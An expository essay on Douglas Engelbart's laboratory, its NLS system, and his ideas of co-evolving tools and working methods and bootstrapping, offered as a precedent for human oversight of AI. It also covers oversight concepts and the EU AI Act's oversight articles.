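# Engelbart's co-evolution of tools and working methods as a precedent for human oversight of AI

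## Engelbart's laboratory and the human oversight of AI

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer who ran a computer laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, from 1963 until the late 1970s. The laboratory, which he later named the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), is best known for giving the first public demonstration of the computer mouse. Its larger project was to develop both the oN-Line System (NLS), a shared computer system for writing, programming, planning and communicating, and the working routines of the people who used it. For most of the laboratory's existence, those users were largely the people who built the system.

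Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when necessary. A hospital clinician who can override an automated alert does this, as does a tutor who reads a chatbot's conversations with students. People who oversee AI need software that shows them what it has done, and the skill and habits to judge it. Engelbart's laboratory spent about fifteen years developing software and working habits together, for a different purpose, and left a record of how it went.

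### The laboratory from 1959 to 1978

Engelbart joined SRI in 1957 and in 1959 began planning a research programme on "augmenting" the human intellect with computers, or extending what people can do with their minds. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for the study, which led to a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework*. According to *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a short history by Engelbart's daughter and business partner, Christina Engelbart, the report guided everything the laboratory did afterwards.

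In 1963, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, funded a laboratory for Engelbart. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing programme, had published similar ideas and backed Engelbart despite the doubts of colleagues, some of whom thought the Palo Alto area had too few programmers to justify the expense. The first two years went badly. A separate NASA grant then paid for tests of devices for pointing at things on a screen, which were won by a device that Engelbart had sketched and the engineer Bill English had built. It came to be called the mouse, though Christina Engelbart reports that nobody remembers who first used the name.

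By 1968 the laboratory had a working core system, which Engelbart and English described in a paper for the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The laboratory also demonstrated the system at a special session of the conference. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, Engelbart (1978) recalled operating NLS from a workstation on the podium while two leased television links carried pictures from Menlo Park to an 18-foot screen. During the session he worked on shared documents with staff in the laboratory, some thirty miles away.

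Around 1970 ARC shifted its emphasis from the single user to teams and networks. ARPA had announced in 1967 that it would connect the thirteen computer laboratories it funded, and ARC became the second site on that network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Engelbart offered to run its Network Information Center, a directory of what the connected sites had to share. The staff, including that centre, reached 47 at its peak. They added features for collaboration and reworked the architecture so that a user could reach other programs, including those on other computers, through the same commands.

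In 1974 ARC began selling subscriptions to NLS, mostly to government clients who connected over the ARPANET. This was an odd business for a non-profit research institute, and Engelbart defended it on research grounds. He wrote that many technical problems remained, but that the problems concerning people and organisations were harder and more numerous. To study those, ARC needed a good number of people who used the tools steadily and skilfully in their everyday jobs, and they would stay only if the service was reliable and came with trainers and advisers.

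The service outgrew SRI, which sold the commercial rights in 1977 to Tymshare, a computer services company in Cupertino. The laboratory moved there in 1978. Tymshare renamed the system AUGMENT and shifted the team from research to commercial work.

### What NLS let a user do

A user of NLS sat at a display with a mouse and, optionally, a small keyset for the other hand. The system stored each document as an outline of single paragraphs, so readers could collapse a long file to its top-level headings, or to the first line of every paragraph, and then expand only the part they needed. Links led from a passage in one file to a passage in another, and several windows could show different files at once. Users sent each other messages and whole documents, which the system filed permanently and indexed by number, author and title words. Two people on opposite sides of the country could see the same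 screen and take turns controlling it while they talked by telephone. Engelbart's fullest list of these features dates from 1978, but Christina Engelbart says most of them were in daily use by the early 1970s.

The laboratory also used the system for its own programming. It kept source code, design documents, bug reports, change requests and the reasons for decisions in linked files. Someone puzzled by a piece of code could in principle follow the links back to the reasoning behind it. People reviewing an AI system's work now want to do something similar.

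### What human oversight means

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often explicitly assigned, in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and outputs. These overseers intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that a risk calls for action. Drawing on earlier work, the paper also lists what overseers need to be effective: knowledge of the system, some ability to affect what it does, the ability to stay focused on the task, and a reason to care about it.

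Writers on human oversight often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process would not produce its output without their action, which makes them a necessary step that Baum and Laux liken to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process would run anyway but they could stop it or change the result, much like a switch.

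The difference can be hard to see from outside. At one level of an older, widely used scale of automation, the computer acts only if a human approves. At the next level up, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. An operator might look at the same screen in both cases, but if the operator falls asleep, the first system waits and the second goes ahead. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, although the person's role has changed in kind.

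A person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another at the same time. A driver whose car asks for confirmation before each lane change is in the loop for lane changes. If the same car picks its own route but lets the driver overrule it, the driver is on the loop for navigation.

People on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux separate three:

- Live oversight (they call it synchronous): the person watches the system run and can intervene at once. Their example is a safety operator in a warehouse who follows a fleet of robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.
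- Oversight after the fact (asynchronous): the person reviews what the system has already done and corrects how it will behave next. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied did this when they read logs of an AI learning assistant's chats with statistics students. Their feedback could not change an answer that a student had already read.
- Oversight in advance (anticipatory): the person sets limits before the system acts. Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust how sensitive the brakes are has shaped what the car will do.

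If an office holds a day's automated decisions and releases them only after someone has checked the batch, Baum and Laux count that as live oversight with a delay, because the checker can still stop a bad decision before it takes effect. Limits set in advance count as oversight only if someone can revise them once the system is in use; otherwise they are ordinary design.

A person can hold any of these positions without overseeing the system. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and to intervene, and who is in a position where doing so can substantially reduce the risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without reading, is in the loop but provides no oversight. By their definition, oversight itself is always an on-the-loop role.

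This is stricter than everyday usage and fits poorly with much real review work. In the ordinary sense, a reviewer is a person who examines an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct, reject or report them. Often the reviewer's signature is required and the reviewer takes it seriously. Baum and Laux allow that such a person can also be an overseer. But they warn that someone who helps to run a process may be too close to it to judge it, and they suggest a second, independent reviewer at another level of the organisation.

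Overseers can also lose their distance from a system less visibly. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgment separately from the machine and people who have come to think through it. They describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, and that influence remains even when the clinician overrules an alert. This is a problem because an overseer needs some ability to assess the system independently. Any plan to fit reviewers and their tools closely together must account for this problem, especially when the review tool is itself an AI or relies on the model under review.

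### What EU law asks, and what applies now

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which are either those with uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or those in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. They must also be free to disregard or reverse an output,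 and able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. The article sets no measure of competence and lets deployers organise the work as they see fit.

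As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but weeks before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

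Even under the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Since February 2025 the Act has imposed a weaker duty on providers and deployers, who must attend to the "AI literacy" of staff who work with AI. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but the European Union softened this in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's older data protection law, is also in force. It restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", which Baum and Laux read as a demand for a human in the loop. They think it protects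 people less well than Article 14 could, because its wording may allow a human to approve automated decisions without scrutiny.

### The question

Under the AI Act, a provider does most of the work on tools, including building the interface, and a deployer, possibly in another country and another trade, finds someone competent to use it. At ARC the same small group did both jobs. When a new feature changed how its members worked, their new habits gave them ideas for further changes to the software. Engelbart called this mutual adjustment co-evolution. Because the group used NLS to build NLS, they hoped each improvement would help them make the next, and he called this bootstrapping.

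Engelbart was writing about offices and engineering projects in 1978. The idea that the same approach could help people who check AI is an inference, not a claim he made, and no published study appears to have tested the comparison directly. If reviewing AI well depends on both tools and working methods, the comparison depends on whether the people responsible for reviewing can develop the two together, as ARC did, and so keep reviewers competent as the systems they review improve.

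## Co-evolution and bootstrapping in Engelbart's framework

Engelbart worked out his case for developing tools and working methods together before he had a laboratory to try it in. In a memoir published with *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, he recalled that around 1960 the specialists he approached kept translating his plans into the terms of their own fields. One researcher grew angry when Engelbart would not accept that his idea was simply information retrieval. A report from RAND, an American research institute, then convinced him that work belonging to no established discipline needs a conceptual framework before experiments, so he wrote the 1962 report to supply one.

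### The H-LAM/T system

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, began with how little people can do using only their senses, muscles and native wits. A person with normal abilities but no experience of modern life could not drive through traffic or request a library book. Those who can do such things rely on what Engelbart called augmentation means, which he sorted into four classes:

- artifacts, or physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers
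- language, which for him covered both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols that stand for them
- methodology, meaning the methods, procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal
- training, which brings the person's skill with artifacts, language and methods up to a usable level

He called the combination an H-LAM/T system: a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained.

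To write a memo, a person needs the concept of a memorandum, a typewriter, a routine for planning, drafting, copying and sending, and some practice. The writer can plan a one-paragraph note entirely in their head, and the typewriter prints each character on its own, but most of the work is what Engelbart called composite, meaning that the person and the machine each do part of it. He therefore credited the ability to write a memo to the whole system of person, concepts, tools, methods and training.

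Engelbart's colleagues joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he traced to the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. He came to accept the term on the condition that the person's native intelligence is understood to stay the same, while the amplified intelligence belongs to the person together with the language, artifacts and methods. Applied to the oversight of AI, this would mean that a reviewer's competence belongs partly to a particular set of tools and procedures, and that the reviewer might lose some of it by moving to an office that uses different ones.

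### Why a small change can spread

Engelbart described everything an H-LAM/T system does as a hierarchy of processes. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and so on up to organising a committee or changing a policy. Someone also has to decide which steps to take and check that they went well. Engelbart compared this organising work to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hires subcontractors and supervises them. In an H-LAM/T system one person fills all of these roles, so attention spent on organising is not available for the job itself.

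To show how a change low in the hierarchy can affect the levels above it, Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader attached. The writer sweeps the reader along a line of typed text and the machine types it again, in effect copying and pasting on paper. At first this only saves retyping. But easy copying also changes how the writer drafts, because thoughts can be put down in any order and rearranged later. It also becomes practical to keep special files, add to them during one job and draw on them in the next. These files let the writer manage procedures that would once have been too complicated.

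In Engelbart's framework, people build their higher-level methods around the effort that lower-level steps require, and they avoid methods that would need too much copying or searching. When a step becomes easier, some of those methods become worth using. Changes at a higher level can also affect lower levels, because a new high-level procedure may give people a use for an ability they had not been using.

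Engelbart wrote that a change in language, artifacts or methods matters only through its use in some process. Someone who bought a writing machine but kept drafting as before would gain only a little speed. He also thought that improving the whole system would require experiments, because no existing theory could evaluate its performance.

### The brick and the pencil

Engelbart's report describes one experiment he ran himself, in support of a bolder claim. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits how its members see the world. Engelbart proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads, such as pencil and paper, directly affect both how their language develops and how well they can think. Because it was hard to test this by improving those means, he tested it by making them worse.

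Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and to ordinary handwriting. The test sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization", took 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 42 seconds with the brick, even though the writer hurried, which required large letters. The brick also made the writing less precise, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm.

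Engelbart then speculated that if the brick had been the best writing tool available, commerce and government would have kept different records, fewer people would have attempted long calculations or careful written arguments, and our concepts would have developed differently. The experiment recorded only speed, neatness and fatigue over a few words, and the report describes no group of test subjects and no period of practice. Engelbart claimed only some "intuitive substantiation" for the hypothesis.

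The experiment shows that a worse tool makes a low-level process slower and more tiring, which is the first step of Engelbart's argument, but it cannot show that people reorganise their higher-level work as a result. Making a tool worse is also not simply the reverse of making it better, because a person who loses the use of a pencil must immediately give up or change whatever depended on it, while a person who gains a better one can ignore most of what it makes possible.

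Engelbart left the brick out of the corresponding passage in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), a shorter version of the report, perhaps because he saw that the brick proved little. He kept a thought experiment about a cheap pocket device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and asked how vocabulary, schooling and organisations would change if everyone had carried one for generations.

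### What co-evolution means

The 1962 report speaks of a "guided evolutionary process". Thirty years later, Engelbart (1992), in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, described the same idea in terms of two systems:

- The tool system contains the media, equipment and software with which people view, retrieve, change and send information. It corresponds roughly to the artifacts of 1962.
- The human system contains language, methods, skills and training, along with things that the four classes of 1962 had not listed separately, including customs, attitudes and the way an organisation divides up its work.

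Co-evolution occurs when changes in each of the two systems prompt changes in the other. In Engelbart's programme, people bring this about on purpose. In their magazine article *Working Together*, Engelbart and Lehtman (1988) called the two systems "equally important" for people who use computers to work together.

In co-evolution, tools and working methods must each change the other. If an office buys new software and retrains its staff to use it, the tool has changed how people work, but their new habits have not yet changed the tool. Engelbart's imaginary typewriter could lead to both kinds of change. Its owners might start keeping files of reusable passages. As the files grow and passages become hard to find, the maker adds an index to the next model. The owners can then use the index to share their files, which creates further demands.

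That example needs no plan, and most co-evolution in history has happened this way. New equipment reaches the market slowly, people adjust their habits a little, and their new habits eventually create demand for something more radical. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988), an account of Engelbart's scheme, observes that the systems people use to extend their abilities have often developed unconsciously. Engelbart held that co-evolution happens anyway and "should be explicitly cultivated" (*Improving Our Ability to Improve*, 2003). In a deliberate programme, a group looks for changes to both tools and methods, tries them together and keeps what works. In the 1962 report, he predicted that this would be much faster than leaving it to the market, but he gave no comparison to support the prediction.

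Others had argued before Engelbart that tools and working arrangements belong together. In 1951 Eric Trist, a psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of British coal mines that had adopted the "longwall" method. Under older methods, a pair of miners, perhaps with a helper or two, did the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the seam. The new method used mechanical cutters and conveyors along a much longer face and split the job among specialised groups on three shifts. Each shift depended on the one before but hardly met it. Trist and Bamforth reported that miners blamed other shifts for problems, stayed away from work and settled into low output. The machinery worked, but the way work was organised around it had broken up the small groups that used to cope with trouble underground.

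Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of coal mining helped to found sociotechnical design, which aims to fit a workplace's equipment and social organisation to each other. Engelbart would have agreed with this aim, but sociotechnical design began with finding a good arrangement for a particular workplace, often with advice from outside researchers, while Engelbart wanted one group to keep changing both its tools and its working methods indefinitely. The miners could not rebuild the conveyor, though they could perhaps reorganise their shifts. Later sociotechnical designers, however, also came to treat design as never finished.

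The idea in computing closest to Engelbart's co-evolution is the task-artifact cycle, which the human-computer interaction researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described in the early 1990s. The tasks people want to do set the requirements for a new product. Using the product changes those tasks, so the designers of the next version face different requirements. To anticipate the changes, Carroll and Rosson advised designers to write scenarios of people using the product and to state the effects they expected each feature to have.

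The cycle occurs in designed products whether or not anyone plans for it, and a product's designers and users may never meet. Carroll and Rosson address their advice to designers, who act mainly by changing the product. Engelbart wanted the working methods to be designed and tested as well. A team that followed Carroll and Rosson's advice and also experimented with its users' routines would be doing much the same thing as Engelbart.

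### Why the human system might be slower

A central worry in Engelbart's framework is that tools change faster than people can learn to use them well. The plainest statement of this is in *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier*, from the Doug Engelbart Institute, which carries on his work. It describes the human system as "generally much slower to adapt" and warns that letting the human and tool systems drift too far apart may cause "de-augmentation", or a loss of ability. Engelbart's own papers give several reasons why people might adapt more slowly, but none of them measures how fast either system changes.

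In the 1962 report, Engelbart argued that the mind moves in small steps, each dependent on earlier ones, so people cannot jump to a new way of working however good it is. Things that people share, such as language, also have to change gradually. He pointed out that English has changed far less since Shakespeare than the world it describes, and that if it had kept pace, nobody could still read Shakespeare.

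By 1992 Engelbart was thinking about organisations, which have to keep working while they change. Too many of their abilities depend on human habits for anyone to redesign them all at once. He also argued that digital technology had changed in scale more abruptly than anything organisations had ever had to absorb in a few decades.

The last reason is that the human side has been neglected. In a 1998 talk on how organisations might keep up, published as *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999), Engelbart said that no gadget had ever made a real difference until the human system adapted to it. His co-speaker, a programmer from the original laboratory who had moved to Sun Microsystems, said that engineers could build gadgets faster than anyone could absorb them, but that no comparable science existed for developing the human side.

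If the human side lags behind the tools because few people work on it, more effort could close some of the gap, but if people are naturally slow to adapt, toolmakers can only wait for them or make the tools simpler. Engelbart's programme needs neglect to be at least part of the explanation.

Engelbart and English (1968) reported in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* that people generally needed only about five hours of practice to make the one-handed keyset worth using. This is a small piece of evidence that an individual skill can change quickly when someone has designed it and others are willing to practise. Shared language, job divisions and customs are harder to change because many people have to change together. An organisation that reviews AI outputs may face the same difficulty if it has to revise its checks, job roles and training each time a supplier replaces the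 model.

### Bootstrapping

In his 1962 report, Engelbart proposed helping computer programmers first and gave nine reasons. Several are practical. A programmer can work alone on realistic problems, needs relatively little reference material, and writes in a language that a computer can already process. A programmer's skill is also easier to measure than that of most other people who solve complex problems, because one can check whether the program works.

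The ninth reason became the basis of his method. Research on augmentation involved a lot of programming, so anything that made programmers more effective would also speed up the research. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. His researchers were developing aids for people who deal with complex intellectual problems, a group that included the researchers themselves.

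Bootstrapping means having the people who build a system use it for their own work, so that each improvement helps them make the next. The name comes from an old joke about lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Engelbart proposed having four to six people work on improving their own programming, focusing on the kind their research required. They would start with simple aids for writing and editing text, then build more advanced ones. He wanted the early versions to be rough and temporary because the group would learn from using them and might find that its first ideas were wrong.

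The laboratory adopted this plan. Engelbart and English wrote in 1968 that "the research group is also the subject group in the experiment". Ten of the twelve display consoles were normally in the research staff's offices, and only the staff used the computer that ran them. The group aimed to do all its work through the system, from scratch notes to finished reports.

Co-evolution and bootstrapping can exist separately. A factory's engineers and machine operators might keep adjusting the machines and work routines to each other. That would be co-evolution, but not bootstrapping, because the machines would not help the engineers design better machines. Programmers might use each version of a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, to build the next version without changing their working habits. That would be bootstrapping with no change to the human system. Engelbart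 combined the two because he wanted the group's tools and methods to improve together, and at an increasing rate.

Bootstrapping also affected how Engelbart measured success. He had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he wanted only enough formal method to tell when the group had improved and which of two competing innovations was worth more. He expected real progress to be obvious to the people making it, and suggested bringing in more science if it was not obvious after a year or so. This expectation is reasonable for programmers, who find out fairly soon whether a program runs. A person checking an AI system's work may never learn of the mistakes they missed, and could feel more effective without being so.

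### A, B and C activities

In later papers, Engelbart explained bootstrapping by dividing an organisation's work into three kinds. A activities are its main business, B activities improve how it does A, and C activities improve how it does B. Health Progress, a magazine for Catholic health care organisations, gives new system software and advice from consultants as examples of B, and more efficient pilot projects as an example of C.

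Suppose a hospital department checks discharge letters drafted by an AI system. Reviewers read and correct the letters (the A activity). A small team improves the checking software and the reviewers' checklist (B). The team takes months to learn whether each change has helped, so someone devises a quicker way to test changes (C).

Some invented figures show why Engelbart cared about the difference. The department starts by checking 1,000 letters a month, and the team's improvements raise that figure by 10 every month, with the standard of checking unchanged. The hospital can afford one of three extra investments. Larger screens for the reviewers (A) would add 100 letters a month at once. A second programmer for the team (B) would double the monthly gain to 20. The quicker tests (C) would make the monthly gain itself grow, to 12 in the first month, 14 in the second, 16 in the third and so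 on.

| Investment | Letters checked in month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,060 | 1,120 | 1,240 |
| A: larger screens | 1,160 | 1,220 | 1,340 |
| B: second programmer | 1,120 | 1,240 | 1,480 |
| C: quicker tests | 1,102 | 1,276 | 1,840 |

Engelbart made the same point mathematically in 1992: spending on B raises the slope of the improvement curve (its first derivative), and spending on C raises the rate at which the slope increases (the second derivative). In the example, C is the worst of the three investments after six months and overtakes the others only in the tenth month. A manager who has to show results within half a year would buy the screens. This may help explain the Doug Engelbart Institute's observation that most organisations have some C activity but it is usually "weak and haphazard".

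The figures for C depend on the gains continuing to grow, but Engelbart acknowledged in 2003 that returns on B eventually fall off, and the same could happen to C. He also thought C was the easiest kind of work for rivals to share. His example was the quality movement in industry, where competing companies developed benchmarks and standards together and then used them separately. Hospitals could share a method for testing review software in the same way.

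Bootstrapping occurs when the products of B or C also help the people who made them. Suppose the team builds a feature that links each sentence in a letter to the entry in the patient's record that it is based on. Reviewers use it to check letters, and the team uses it to trace errors to their causes, so the feature speeds up both A and B. The larger screens, by contrast, help the team only if it gets some too.

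Bootstrapping therefore goes beyond a firm using its own product, because the product must also help the firm make the next version. A company that sells payroll software will find faults sooner if it pays its own staff with it, but better payroll software does not help anyone write payroll software. Programmers at a company that makes a code editor, however, can use each version to write the next. Engelbart also used this effect to decide what to work on, whereas a company that merely uses what it sells has already chosen its product for other reasons. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he gave priority to the capabilities that would bring the greatest gains to everyone along the chain, from the first innovators to the organisations they served.

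### The objection that builders are untypical users

People who build a system know why it works as it does, can fix what annoys them and may enjoy learning complicated commands. If they design for themselves, they may build something that suits nobody else. Bootstrapping could make this worse, since people who had already grown used to one version would shape the next.

Engelbart and English accepted in 1968 that their system would reflect the needs of its builders. They wrote that it was aimed at "a system-development project team" and not at computer users in general. Their main goal was to learn how to design such systems. They considered a system well suited to building complex computer systems a valuable secondary benefit. They hoped to pass on their work, whole or as separate concepts, principles and techniques, to people developing systems for other fields. These builders would be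 the first outsiders to benefit, and would adapt the methods for lawyers, say, or doctors.

Engelbart's 1962 report proposed that, once the approach had proved successful, one group would go on improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into practical systems for the outside world. The first general system would come with two sets of tools, one for solving problems and one for making further tools, so that users could adapt the system to their own jobs.

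This answers the objection as far as the research goes. An experiment on how builders can improve their own work has to use builders, and the untypical design does no harm if other people receive the means to make their own. But this answer depends on those people having the time, skill and authority to do so, and in 1968 Engelbart and English could only hope that they would. As early as 1962, Engelbart had warned in his report that by the time the new techniques were ready, getting people to accept and apply them might be "the most critical problem of all".

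## What the laboratory achieved and where its method failed

Engelbart expected people to notice when they were making progress, and ARC measured little of its own progress. The laboratory did collect figures in experiments on pointing devices and the one-handed keyset. But the evidence for its larger claim, that a team working through NLS does better intellectual work, comes mostly from the people who built the system and the people they impressed.

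### The pointing-device tests

In 1964 and 1965 the laboratory compared several ways of selecting text on a screen. Card, English and Burr (1978) list a light pen, a Grafacon tablet, the mouse and two joysticks, one controlling the cursor's position and the other its speed. Engelbart (1973) also mentions a knee control that his group had "lashed together". The group also tried a foot mouse. In a 1984 message reproduced in *Doug Engelbart Discusses Mouse Alternatives*, Engelbart recalled that it worked, but that he could not control it finely and his leg tended to cramp.

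A computer ran the tests and recorded speed, errors and how long people took to go from pointing with one hand to typing with both. Engelbart wrote that this delay, to the group's surprise, was one of the more important factors in choosing a device. Repeatedly picking up and putting down a light pen while editing is tiring and frustrating. A mouse stays where the hand left it and lets the user shift position during a long session. It also needs no special surface, and Engelbart had watched people steer it over and around the papers and coffee cups on their desks.

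Accounts differ on how clearly the mouse won. In a recollection reproduced in an online textbook from Ohio State University, Engelbart said that it "won in every category". In the original paper, *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) concluded more cautiously that the choice of device depended less on differences in speed and accuracy than on what else the hand had to do and how easily it could reach the device and take control of it.

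Both accounts could be true if the mouse was slightly faster and much more convenient. Card and colleagues confirm that the mouse had the best average time in the 1967 study, but they note that the paper did not report how much the results varied, so a small lead could have been luck. The mouse also did best in their own experiment, which compared it with a joystick and two arrangements of keys. Bill English worked on both studies.

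The 1967 finding fits Engelbart's framework. A device that does well in a test of pointing alone may do badly in work that mixes pointing with typing, so designers have to study the tool and the routine together.

### Learning the keyset

The keyset had five keys, which a user pressed in 31 combinations, or chords, to enter letters and other characters. In *Explorations in the Automation of Sensorimotor Skill Training*, Engelbart and Sorenson (1965) used it to test whether a computer could teach a physical skill. In their main experiment, 18 women from outside SRI, all experienced touch typists, practised on five consecutive days. Six learned from a printed code sheet, six saw lights that showed which keys to press, and six felt jets of air on the fingers they should use.

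After about two and a half hours at the keys, the women entered about 89 per cent of characters correctly in a final eight-minute test, at roughly one character a second. No method of prompting was better than the others. The air jets were hard to tell apart. In a separate test, nine women correctly identified only 57 per cent of the air patterns, against 96 per cent of the light patterns. Another three women trained with a display that showed which character they had entered and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, though Engelbart and Sorenson advised caution about a group that small.

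One character a second is about 12 words a minute, far slower than a touch typist. The keyset was useful because it let people enter short commands while keeping the other hand on the mouse and their eyes on the screen. Engelbart and English's 1968 estimate of five hours, reproduced in Invisible Revolution's *chord command*, is consistent with these figures. It drew on general experience as well as experiment.

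The Doug Engelbart Institute later claimed that tests in the early 1960s showed that temporary secretarial helpers "mastered the keyset in less than two hours", however they were trained. If this refers to the same research, it overstates the result, because the women in the main experiment were still getting about one character in nine wrong after more than two hours. Later accounts also exaggerate the mouse's results by saying it won in every category.

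The chords were also only a small part of what an NLS user had to learn. Neither experiment tested the command language, the conventions for organising files, or the habits of a team that kept all its work in those files.

### The evidence on teamwork

In *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967), Engelbart, English and Rulifson wrote that they judged the value of a new feature by how much more effective it made them. They produced the report on the system, and nobody retyped any of its text for later drafts or the final printing.

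Engelbart and colleagues wrote that the group had followed its 1962 plan closely, but with "more frustrations and mistakes than somehow seem appropriate". They said its members could sense that they were working on the forerunners of something radically different, but had not yet managed to see it as a whole.

Demonstrations won people over. Charles Irby went to the 1968 conference session not knowing what to expect, was "completely blown away", and told English that he thought he could help. He later joined ARC's staff. In his 1973 paper, Engelbart offered to lend sceptics a film. A film can show practised people moving quickly through their files, but not whether they make better plans or write programs with fewer faults.

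Jeanne North, a research analyst at ARC, was more critical. In *Experimental Development of a Small Computer-Augmented Information System* (1973), she looked for weaknesses to balance the general enthusiasm. She described how an office would handle its information with and without the computer tools. She found that, for books and reports from outside the office, the computer often replaced one time-consuming task with another.

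North also warned that nobody had developed a method for studying such systems, so she had chosen what to examine by intuition. People changed how they worked as the tools changed, and some tasks were already so different that she found it hard to compare the old and new ways of doing them.

ARC did try to set up regular evaluation. Stanford Research Institute's *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976), which covers March 1972 to June 1974, describes an Analysis group that was to study what users needed and how well NLS served them. ARC brought in an operations researcher with little interest in the technology for its own sake to lead this work. It then halted the work "temporarily" because its funding had changed and it urgently needed trained people to support outside users. The laboratory continued to measure other things, such as each user's processor time.

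No controlled comparison of teams with and without NLS appears to exist. Changing tasks would have made one difficult, but two teams, only one of them using NLS, could still have written the same program while outsiders judged the results. The belief that NLS made its builders better at their work rests largely on their own judgment. It was easy for them to tell whether editing had become faster, but much harder to tell whether their designs had improved.

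### Taking NLS to other people

From 1972 ARC worked deliberately on getting outsiders to use NLS. In their chapter on this work in the Stanford Research Institute report, Richard Watson, Engelbart and James Norton reported that papers, films and demonstrations had not been enough, and that people needed to do their everyday work on the system.

ARPANET users could already do some of this through the Network Information Center, which offered recorded messages, a searchable database and printed directories. By mid-1974 the centre had cut back these experimental services and mainly kept directories of people and resources. The directories were also the service that required the least change in how people worked.

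The subscription service attracted more serious users. In a note added to her report, North listed eight organisations that had joined, including ARPA, the Rome Air Development Center, Bell Canada and the Educational Testing Service.

Most outside users, however, lacked suitable display terminals, so they worked with a typewriter version of NLS that felt quite different from the system ARC's staff used. ARC developed a device called the Lineprocessor, which cost about $2,000 and let inexpensive display terminals run the full version with a mouse and keyset, but it was only just coming into use in mid-1974. The response of these early subscribers is therefore weak evidence of what outsiders would have thought of NLS with a screen and a mouse.

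ARC also had trouble teaching people. Dirk van Nouhuys and James Bair, who ran much of the training, reviewed the teaching methods the laboratory had tried. One was a series of notes called "folklore", which described customary ways of working rather than the rules of the command language.

| Training method | Result, according to van Nouhuys and Bair |
|---|---|
| Workbooks with instructions for every keystroke | Little used |
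| Documents on the philosophy and procedures around NLS | Little read, as far as they knew |
| "Folklore" notes | Distant users rarely filed them properly or used them |
| Online seminars on less familiar features | Local users said they wanted to improve but stayed away |
| Courses taught in person | Many people learned, but only if they kept using NLS afterwards |
| Watching an experienced user through linked terminals | An important way to spread skills |
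| Answering questions in the shared terminal area | Effective, but it took up experienced users' time |

People learned best from someone who already knew the system, but ARC had few such people to spare, so it asked each subscribing organisation to provide a "workshop architect" who would plan how its technology and training should develop in stages. The idea drew on research by Thomas Allen, who had found that new technology usually enters an organisation through a few people who know both the organisation and the outside world. ARC assigned its own staff to work with the architects and advised organisations to start with a small group. The plan was sensible, but it depended on each organisation finding a suitable person and giving them enough time.

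ARC's feedback system was more successful. Users sent complaints, suggestions and praise through the computer to a single file. A developer reviewed the reported bugs several times a week, and users received a message when anything happened to their reports. Susan Lee and Kirk Kelley, who described the system, counted about 10 to 15 reports a week from January 1974. Developers used the list of reports to decide what to work on next.

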